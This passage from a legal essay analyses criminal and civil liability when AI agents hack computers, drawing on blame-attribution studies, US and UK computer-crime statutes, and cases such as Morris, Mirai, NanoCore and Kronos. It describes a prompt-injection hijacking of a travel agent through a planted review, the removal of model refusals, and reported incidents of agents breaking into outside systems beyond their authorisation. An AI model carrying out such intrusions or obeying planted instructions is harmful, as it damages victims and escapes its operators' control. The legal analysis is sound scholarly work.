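*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read about an AI that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The table gives average ratings for four versions of the story, each read by about 50 to 80 people.

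| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to break into accounts | 86.8 | 47.5 | Not mentioned |
| The same, and the developer had found that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The user asks for quick money, and the AI decides to hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.8 | Not mentioned |
| The same, but the developer skimped on safety tests and the user left the AI unsupervised | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

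The story of the malicious user and the knowing developer is closest to the unleashing case, although this user had not removed any safeguards. Participants blamed the developer heavily but still blamed the user. The three averages add up to more than 214, so people were not dividing a fixed amount of blame. When the developer was careless, however, participants rated the user who had only asked for quick money about 13 points lower, even though in that version he had also gone shopping and left the AI running.

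People also judged humans more harshly than machines for the same act. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the bank and the person obeyed, the person's blame averaged 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a person. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference in three studies, where blame depended on which party had broken a norm. The results may differ partly because an AI that follows orders looks more like a tool. Obedience can't be the full explanation, though, because Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed humans more when the hacker had chosen the crime independently.

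None of these stories involves a hijacking. The closest case comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 199 American mock jurors each divided 100% of the legal fault in two invented cases. In the relevant case, a fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings on a forum. A scammer, whom the police never found, used one of them to trick her husband out of $100,000. The response form didn't let jurors assign any fault to the scammer. On average, they put roughly 80% on the fan and 20% on the family, close to the split the researchers had designed the story to suggest. A travel company whose attacker has vanished could likewise be assigned most of the fault if jurors had no way to assign any to the attacker.

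The same experiment tested where people move the blame they had placed on the AI. Of the participants who passed the relevant checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the participant cut the company to 30% and raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%. The company would have had 55% if it had taken over the AI's whole share. In 73% of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Much of that movement is arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion also raises the user's and victim's shares. In 27% of the allocations where the comparison was possible, the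 shift to the user or the victim was larger than proportional scaling would produce.

Companies may receive less blame simply because people are made to divide it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies in which people blamed an AI more when they saw a humanlike mind in it. Some participants read descriptions that gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, these descriptions reduced blame for the company behind the AI when participants had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing minds in everyday AI systems, so the effect may depend on how a product is presented.

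Technical detail can also shift blame. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had only asked for quick money averaged 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. Blame on the user who had ordered the break-in did not change significantly. Explaining an agent's architecture in court may therefore help a careless user more than one who intended the harm.

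## Prosecuting the person who hijacked or released the agent

Few people would hesitate to blame the attacker in the hijacking case or the extortionist in the unleashing case. Convicting them is harder, because a prosecutor must prove each element of a particular offence beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases an agent, rather than the defendant, entered the victim's computers, and in the unleashing case the agent also picked the victim.

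The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every computer connected to the internet. Its main offences combine up to four elements: access to a computer, lack of authorisation, a mental state and, for some offences, damage.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term for a first offence |
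|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access, without authorisation or beyond it, that yields information | 1 year, or 5 if done for financial gain |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Unauthorised access, knowingly and with intent to defraud, that furthers the fraud and obtains something of value | 5 years |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage | 10 years |
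| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage | 5 years |
| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | 1 year |
| Extortion, (a)(7) | Intent to extort, and a message that threatens a computer or its data, or demands money over damage already done | 5 years |

The higher limits for intentional and reckless damage apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or interference with a patient's care. The clinic's $10 million loss would be enough. If the extortionist intentionally damaged the clinic's systems and recklessly caused a patient's death, he could face life in prison.

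Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Locking the clinic's records is clearly damage. Copying card details leaves the originals intact, so a prosecutor in the hijacking case would be safer charging the information and fraud offences.

### Who gained access

The Act punishes a person who accesses a computer, so when an agent gains access, a court has to decide whose access it is. The Ninth Circuit issued the first appeals ruling on this question on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a case about shopping.

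Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Its optional Assistant can shop on Amazon inside the user's password-protected account. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon, which had told Perplexity to keep its AI products away, sued in November 2025. In March a district judge barred the Assistant from Amazon, finding that it probably had the users' permission to enter but not Amazon's.

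The appeals court lifted the ban because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had gained access to Amazon's servers. It reasoned that "whoever" in the Act means a person, and that the Assistant is a tool. Only the user's browser communicated with the servers, so the user gained access, with the tool's help. The judges added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. According to Stockopedia, one judge had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. EFF, a digital rights group whose technical description the court adopted, points out that treating the Assistant as a tool made that question irrelevant.

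Although Perplexity won, the ruling would help a prosecutor in the unleashing case. If the user of a tool is the one who gains access, the extortionist can't avoid responsibility by saying that software broke into the clinic while he was asleep. The access was also clearly unauthorised, because the clinic gave nobody permission.

The court did not decide whether Perplexity could face other claims, such as tort claims for compensation, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself gain access. It also did not rule on authorisation, so it is unclear whether a user's permission is enough once a site's owner has objected. In an earlier case, the same court had required Power Ventures to have permission from both Facebook and its users. The law firm Ropes & Gray's client alert *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result may differ for agents that contact a site from the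 provider's servers or act with less direction from the user. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues against relying on which computer contacts the site, because AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers. Wu would ask whose errand the agent was running. That test was designed for commercial disputes, but it also suits the hijacking case. On Wu's test, the agent that opened the card records had stopped running the customer's errand, which was to compare hotels, and was running the attacker's. If the person who gave an agent its task were always the one who gained access, the customer would be the one who opened those records.

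A prosecutor has a stronger case under another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), which punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they had performed it themselves. The attacker's lawyer would argue that there was no crime to cause, since the travel company's agent opened the company's own records with the company's permission. But the statute requires a court to treat the attacker as having opened those records personally, and the attacker had no permission. This application to prompt injection is untested, though the best-known early case under the Act supports it.

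### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to demonstrate how weak computer network security was. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without further instructions. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes four ways Morris's worm got in: a bug in an email program, a bug in a program for looking up other users, a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, and guessing passwords.

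Morris didn't intend to crash anything. He programmed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and make the worm easier to notice. Other programmers could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. He released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT, to hide where it came from, and machines soon crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

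At that time the Act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that the government also had to prove that he intended the loss. The court held that intending the access was enough, mainly because Congress had changed the wording. The 1984 version put a mental-state term before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put one only before the access.

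He also argued that, since he had accounts on several computers on the network, he had at most exceeded his authorisation. The court answered that he had not used the email and lookup programs for anything related to their intended function, but had found holes in them that let him into other people's computers. Morris avoided prison. The trial judge put him on probation for three years, fined him $10,050, ordered 400 hours of community service and made him pay for his own supervision.

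The reasoning about intended function applies well to the attacker in the hijacking case. The travel company let its agent read reviews to learn about hotels, but the attacker used a review to get at card details.

### A user who did not choose the target

The ruling on intent matters more for the extortionist. Morris did not choose each computer his worm entered, and the court upheld his conviction without requiring him to have targeted a particular one. By the same reasoning, a user who orders an agent to break into businesses and demand ransoms intends the break-ins, even if he has never heard of the clinic.

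However, Morris wrote the methods of entry into his program, whereas the extortionist gave his agent a goal and let it choose the methods. Extortion doesn't always require hacking, since an agent could threaten to publish embarrassing photographs. The prosecutor would therefore have to prove that the extortionist meant the agent to get into computers without permission, and would look for evidence in his instructions, the tools he supplied and his reasons for removing the refusals. The prosecutor would probably persuade a jury. If the extortionist had told the agent only to make money, *Morris* would be little help, because it still requires intentional access. It would be just as little help against the Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list.

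Congress has also rewritten the damage offence. *Cybercrime's Scope* (Kerr, 2003) notes that another appeals court, in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), still rejected the argument that the 1994 version required an intent to cause damage. The Act now grades damage by mental state. Someone who did what Morris did would face at most a year in prison for a first offence, unless the government could prove that the damage was reckless or intentional. The extortionist would have more trouble avoiding the higher grades, because he must have known that an agent without refusals might wreck a victim's systems. If he wanted it to lock the clinic's records to force a payment, the damage was intentional.

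The Mirai case shows how prosecutors have handled code that spread beyond its makers' control. In 2016 three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built a program that took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Infected devices searched for others to infect. At its peak this network, or botnet, included hundreds of thousands of devices, and its makers used it to flood websites with traffic. That autumn Jha posted the source code on a criminal forum, and strangers built their own versions. One of these versions helped knock Twitter, Netflix and many other sites offline in October.

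The three pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Act by operating their own botnet. In 2018, after they had helped the FBI with other investigations, a court in Alaska gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. They also had to pay $127,000 in compensation. In a separate case over attacks on Rutgers University, Jha received six months' home confinement and an order to pay $8.6 million. Prosecutors brought another case over the October attack against someone else, who had been a minor at the time and pleaded guilty in 2020. Mirai therefore supports holding a user responsible for an agent he launched, even if it spreads further than he expected. It gives much less support for convicting someone of what strangers do with code he published, which is closer to the liability of toolmakers.

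Neither Morris nor Mirai's creators went to prison for those offences, but the extortionist shouldn't expect the same leniency. In September 2026 a court sentenced a former soldier to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution for conspiring to hack and extort telecommunications companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention an AI agent.

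### When the agent picks its own means

Criminal law has older doctrines for holding a person responsible for someone else's act. One concerns the use of an innocent instrument. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

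An agent is an even simpler instrument in law than a child, because it isn't a person. If the agent reaches the result its user wanted by an unexpected route, *Michael* suggests that the user is still guilty. The doctrine fails when the agent produces a result the user didn't want. Suppose the extortionist's agent, once inside the clinic's network, found a patient's bank password and emptied the account. The extortionist caused the theft in a loose sense, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he caused it wilfully.

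A person can be reckless about a result they didn't want, if they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, argues that prosecutors could use the reckless damage offence against a company that runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. It adds that a similar theory could support a civil claim.

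This argument seems to skip an element. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. *Morris* adds to the difficulty, because the court quoted a Senate report's statement that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Cohen and colleagues cite a case in which a judge allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a customer's car through a software update that did unintended damage, but Porsche had meant to send the update. The argument has the same weakness against Anthropic, whose models got into three organisations' systems because an error had left their test environments online. It is much stronger against the extortionist, who wanted an intrusion and was at best careless about how much it would destroy.

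The doctrine of natural and probable consequences would extend criminal liability furthest. In some American states, a person who helps another commit one crime is also guilty of a further crime the other commits, if it was a foreseeable result of the first. In 2010 the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed applying this doctrine to the programmers and users of AI systems. The extortionist would then be guilty of the theft from the patient if a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

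The natural and probable consequences doctrine normally requires someone else to have committed the further crime, and an agent that is legally a tool can't commit one. The related federal rule makes conspirators responsible for one another's foreseeable crimes, so it doesn't reach a person who acts alone with an agent. The doctrine is also in decline because it allows people to be convicted of serious crimes they never intended. California no longer allows it for murder. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar English rule and held that foreseeing a crime is evidence of intent but not a substitute for it.

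No court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion on its own, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. As the law stands, a person whose lawful request led to a break-in has probably committed no offence under the Act, however careless they were.

### The British offences

The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, set out in section 1, is seeking access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, doubts that this offence would cover an incident like OpenAI's, because no human intended the access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where people negligently or recklessly release a dangerous system.

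Two more serious offences, in sections 3 and 3ZA, include recklessness, but they don't close this gap.

| | Section 3 | Section 3ZA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | The same, if it causes or creates a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security |
| Mental state | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and intending to impair a computer, program or data or being reckless about it | Knowing that the act is unauthorised, and intending the serious damage or being reckless about it |
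| Longest prison term | 10 years | 14 years, or life for some harms, including serious damage that involves death or injury |

Both offences cover causing an act as well as performing it, so they can apply to someone who works through an agent. Section 3 does not require intent or recklessness about any particular computer, so the extortionist could be guilty even though he had never heard of the clinic. He also knew that no victim would consent. Section 3ZA counts disruption of health services as damage to human welfare, and the defendant's act need not be the direct or main cause. A court would still have to decide whether the disruption at one clinic was serious enough.

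The American offence of reckless damage requires intentional access, while these two offences require the person to know that the act is unauthorised. A company testing an agent in what it believes is a sealed sandbox doesn't intend to access an outsider's computer, or know that it is doing anything to one without permission. Recklessness about the resulting damage therefore doesn't make the company guilty in either country.

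In the hijacking case, section 1 fits most easily, because the attacker planted the text to get at data they knew they had no right to see. For section 3, the prosecutor would also have to show that the attacker impaired something, perhaps the agent's operation. English courts have rejected a defence similar to the one the attacker could raise here, that the travel company consented by allowing its agent to read the review. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. The court held that a company which accepts email does not consent to messages sent to disrupt its systems.

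### Charges so far

Public reports since 2025 describe several large intrusions using AI agents, but none seems to mention anyone being charged or convicted for running one. The intrusion closest to deliberate unleashing involved at least 17 organisations in health care, finance and defence. According to Public Citizen's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*, a hacker had Anthropic's Claude find vulnerable targets, write malicious code and draft extortion notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* reported that a researcher had watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies.

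Most of the people police have arrested used AI to write ordinary software. In Japan, AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) described three boys, aged 14 to 16, who allegedly used a program made with ChatGPT against the Rakuten Mobile network. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reported that another boy had admitted taking about 7.25 million membership records from an internet café chain. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026) described a third case, in which a 15-year-old's program cancelled about 46,000 accounts at a streaming service. These cases raise little doubt about who acted, because it is hard to argue that a program following fixed steps chose what to do.

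In the United States, the Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reported an indictment over the theft of about $129 million. This was impersonation fraud, in which people used AI to pose as executives and lawyers.

Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so more cases may follow. Prosecutors will first have to identify those people. The Record reports that investigators in the streaming case identified the boy from communication records, even though he kept changing his internet address. But when Tech Brew's *Claude's hack at it* (2026) reported on a large breach of Mexican government systems in February, nobody had attributed it to any person, group or country.

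If investigators find the Mexican hacker, the records of his agents' sessions would probably be the best evidence of intent. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* counted 1,088 prompts from him and 5,317 resulting commands, about one prompt for every five commands, so he could hardly claim that the agents had acted on their own. A prosecutor would have a harder time proving intent against the beginner described by Fadilpašić (2026) in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, who breached 14 companies while leaving most of the work to the agents.

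## Holding toolmakers responsible for their customers' crimes

A hacker who stays anonymous may have used tools made by someone the police can find. In The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, described a trend of prosecuting people who are easy to identify in place of those who aren't. In the unleashing case, a prosecutor who can't identify the extortionist might instead pursue the developer that published the model's weights, or a stranger who removed the model's refusals and posted the result.

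US federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets an offence as if they had committed it, but the prosecutor must prove that somebody committed the offence and that the defendant did something to help, intending to bring it about. A toolmaker is therefore not guilty merely because a customer committed a crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month. Sugar has many lawful uses, but no honest medical practice could have needed so much morphine, and the company had encouraged the orders with bulk discounts.

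### NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a $25 program for controlling Windows computers remotely. It could log keystrokes, download stored passwords and turn on the webcam. According to The Daily Beast, some commercial technical support products have similar functions. Huddleston launched NanoCore in January 2013 on HackForums, a site where beginners discuss how to break into computers.

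Many of his customers were criminals, and he told them to stop. When he saw a buyer using NanoCore for hacking, he disabled the buyer's copy through Net Seal, a licensing program he had also written. He later removed the password and keystroke functions, which annoyed customers who had bought NanoCore for those features.

Net Seal was a large part of the case against him because other sellers on HackForums used it too. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quoted an indictment alleging that Huddleston had received more than 25,000 payments from Net Seal customers. At least 1,000 came from Zachary Shames, a student. Shames sold a keystroke logger to some 3,000 people, who used it on more than 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, explained that PayPal kept suspending sellers of such programs, so forum members prized anyone who could get payments through. Nixon doubted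 that Huddleston had built Net Seal's copy protection to prevent crime, and thought it was part of the payment system.

Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he intended his products for malicious use. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison, although nobody had accused him of hacking anyone. According to the same office's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect more than 100,000 computers.

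Huddleston's lawyers had asked for six months at most. They conceded, in a passage Cluley quotes in *NanoCore's author didn't hack anyone, but he was imprisoned anyway*, that he broke the law by marketing NanoCore on a website whose users would probably misuse it. That concession goes further than the law, because selling to likely misusers isn't an offence in itself, though it is evidence of the seller's intent. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at EFF, told KrebsOnSecurity that he didn't read the government's case as making it illegal to sell a remote-access tool. Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether he was sincere about the bans and disabled copies.

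### Kronos

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, malware spreading around the world. Several years earlier he had written two malicious programs, UPAS Kit and Kronos, which stole passwords and banking details from infected computers.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *Plea Agreement* (2019) lists the facts Hutchins admitted. A partner known as Vinny advertised and sold the programs, and the two men shared the profits. Vinny's advertisement for UPAS Kit promised that it would install silently without alerting antivirus software, and he offered Kronos on criminal forums for $3,000. Hutchins updated Kronos in February 2015. He also sent it to someone in California who he knew was breaking into payment terminals and cash machines, and helped get it working. Hutchins had hoped to make about $100,000 a year but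 complained in late 2014 that he had earned only $8,000 from five sales. When the Californian asked whether he would sell Kronos without Vinny, Hutchins replied that it was too risky.

Hutchins tried to have the charges dismissed. According to emptywheel's *When Insisting on the Letter of the Law Counts Amounts to Being*, his lawyers argued that the indictment showed no intent to damage computers, that software isn't a "device" under the wiretapping statute, and that the government had not alleged the intent and causation needed for conspiracy. The judge denied every motion. Emptywheel's *MalwareTech's Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins about the Intent of Prosecution* reported that he held the government had alleged enough on damage but would have to prove the intent at trial.

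Hutchins pleaded guilty to two of the ten counts: conspiracy to commit computer fraud and advertising a device for intercepting communications. The plea left open whether writing such code is itself a crime, as the title of *Marcus Hutchins plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code is illegal* (2019) indicates. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported that the judge thought his stopping WannaCry mattered far more than the malware, and sentenced him to time served plus a year of supervised release.

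### What counted against them

Both men knew that some of their buyers were criminals, but the makers of ordinary remote-access software know that too. Knowing that a particular buyer is a criminal is much more damaging. Hutchins knew what the Californian did for a living and still helped install the program. Prosecutors alleged something similar about Huddleston and Shames.

Where and how someone sells a tool helps show which buyers they want. Nixon told KrebsOnSecurity that someone who sold NanoCore on HackForums while scolding people for spying with it was at best the most naive software developer on Earth. Kronos was worse, because Vinny advertised it for theft and concealment.

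The features mattered more for Kronos. A school's IT department could use NanoCore honestly. Kronos hid from antivirus software while it collected banking passwords, and it is hard to think of an honest customer for such a program other than a malware researcher. Each time a toolmaker updates or repairs a program after learning who is buying it, the maker decides again to help them. A toolmaker who published something once and never worked on it again would have made only one such decision, probably before any crime.

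Huddleston's product was more defensible than Hutchins's, but he received a much longer sentence. The difference is a poor guide to the law because Hutchins had helped stop WannaCry, and his judge gave that so much weight. Both cases also ended in guilty pleas, so they are better evidence of what prosecutors think they can prove than of where a court would draw the line.

### Offences aimed at the tool itself

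To convict a toolmaker of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must prove that a customer committed a crime. Some laws remove that requirement by making it an offence to produce or supply the tool.

| Law | Conduct | Required state of mind | Tools covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(1) | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | Intending the tool to be used in a computer misuse offence | Any article, including programs and data |
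| Section 3A(2) | Supplying or offering to supply | Believing that the tool is likely to be used in such an offence | The same |
| Section 3A(3) | Obtaining | Intending to use the tool in such an offence, or obtaining it with a view to its supply for that use | The same |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Producing, selling, distributing or otherwise making available, among other acts | Acting intentionally and without right, with intent that the tool be used in a computer crime | Devices and programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime |
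| US wiretapping statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2512 | Making, possessing, selling or advertising | Knowing or having reason to know what the design is primarily useful for | Devices primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications |

The Budapest Convention (2001) is the main international treaty on computer crime. Its drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. Covering every tool with a criminal use would have been too broad, so they settled on tools designed "primarily" for crime. Article 6 also imposes no liability for making or distributing a tool for lawful purposes, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The United States joined the treaty but reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to tools for damaging data or systems. The country has no general offence of making malware, which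 helps to explain why prosecutors charged Hutchins under a statute about bugging equipment.

Section 3A of the UK Act, which carries up to two years in prison, is broader. It has neither the word "primarily" nor an exception for security testing, and under section 3A(2) a supplier can be guilty without wanting any crime to happen. When Parliament debated the offence in 2006, security researchers, among them Richard Clayton of Cambridge, objected that defenders and intruders use the same software, such as programs that look for open ports or weak passwords. Anyone who puts such a program on the internet for free must expect that some downloaders will be criminals.

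The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, responded with guidance reminding prosecutors that a legitimate industry makes such tools and that they need to establish criminal intent where a tool has both lawful and criminal uses. To judge whether misuse was likely, they should ask whether the maker developed the tool solely to commit computer misuse offences, whether it is widely available through legitimate commercial channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how its use in the offence compared with its original purpose. Prosecutors may also consider whether the maker circulated it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly.

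This answers most of the objection in practice, since nobody following the guidance would prosecute the author of a popular network scanner. But guidance doesn't bind a court, and some of its questions favour large companies over a hobbyist who gives software away. Huddleston similarly complained that the FBI doesn't raid the companies behind better-known remote-access products. Germany dealt with the problem more securely when its constitutional court held in 2009 that a program doesn't fall within the German offence merely because it is suitable for hacking.

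The word "likely" is still ambiguous. It could mean that someone will probably misuse the program, in which case every widely used tool qualifies. Or it could mean that the supplier must believe the particular copy will more likely than not be used in a crime, in which case hardly any general-purpose tool qualifies. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would make a tool's popularity a reason to convict its supplier.

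### Suing the supplier as an accomplice

The clinic can't recover much from the extortionist, so its lawyers might sue a supplier for aiding and abetting him. A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution, but three recent Supreme Court decisions have made this kind of claim hard to win.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that imposes liability for knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism, alleging that the companies knew the group used their platforms for recruitment and fundraising. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in the wrong, and that the companies had mostly just failed to stop the group from using services open to everybody. A plaintiff with weak evidence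 of knowledge needs stronger evidence of assistance, and vice versa. The Court left room for a claim against someone who provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods, citing *Direct Sales*.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers helped with. It considered the makers' failure to police the dealers to be indifference rather than assistance. Mexico also pointed to the makers' military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names, but the Court reasoned that lawful buyers wanted those too.

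*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) notes that a monitoring company had sent Cox more than 160,000 reports of infringement. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that Cox had banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings and closed some accounts. A jury still awarded the record companies a billion dollars. In March the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, though AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in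 Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor would have kept other forms of secondary liability available.

These cases interpret federal law on terrorism, guns and copyright, so a state court could apply a looser test in a case about a hacked clinic. It may not want to, because *Taamneh* drew heavily on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. English courts have been cautious as well. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords refused to hold the maker of a twin-deck tape recorder jointly liable for customers' home copying, even though it had advertised how well the machine copied tapes.

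None of this protects a supplier from claims that it was careless or supplied a defective product. A special federal statute gives gun makers that protection, but AI developers have no equivalent.

### Four suppliers of AI

A general-purpose laboratory that sells access to a hosted model is much like Cox. It knows that some of its millions of customers are criminals, but it bans criminal use, and nearly everything it sells has lawful uses. Unlike a toolmaker, it never finishes supplying the tool, because the model runs on the laboratory's own computers.

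Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions an English case, *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car's owner was guilty of dangerous driving because he sat beside the driver and did nothing. Krook thinks an AI developer isn't in the passenger seat when a user gives instructions. That seems only partly right for a hosted model. The developer doesn't watch most conversations, but it does watch some, and it can stop them. If its staff found that one account was extorting clinics and left it open because the customer paid well, they would be in much the same position as the company that kept shipping morphine. Avoiding the evidence on purpose wouldn't help, since American courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

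The publisher of an open-weight model knows less and can do less. It can't see who runs the model, and it supplies no further help after the download. It also trained the model to refuse some requests, which is evidence that it didn't want customers like the extortionist. The publisher would therefore not be liable under American law on aiding and abetting in the unleashing case. In Britain the weights are an "article", since the definition includes data, and the publisher certainly believed that somebody would misuse them. On the sensible reading of "likely", that belief isn't enough to make it liable. This could change if the publisher released a model specialised for breaking into computers, with no refusals, and promoted it on a criminal forum.

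Someone who publishes a version of a model with the refusals removed is the hardest of the four to judge, because removing refusals doesn't show what the publisher intended. Security testers want models that will write attack code, and some people want fiction without lectures. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found were ambiguous in the same way, so it would be difficult to prove that a publisher believed any given copy was likely to be used in a crime.

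The evidence would have to come from what this publisher did. A page that recommends the model for ransomware or a history of answering users who ask why their attack isn't working is much stronger evidence of guilt than a model card that explains the method to researchers. An American defendant could also invoke freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though nobody has settled whether it also protects model weights, which humans can't read.

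The seller of an agent advertised for crime has almost no defence, because the advertisement shows what the seller intends. This is true even if the underlying model is lawful or another company's agent could do the same things. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum promoted a chatbot called WormGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT without its limits. An agent advertised as able to find victims and negotiate ransoms would be a more capable product of the same kind. In Britain, offering it for sale is already an offence. An American prosecutor would normally need to show that a customer had used the agent or that a partner had agreed to the plan, so a lone seller whose only buyer was an undercover officer might be harder to convict. In a civil case, *Cox* would leave a seller who advertises an agent for crime open to liability.

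### Making jailbreaking an offence

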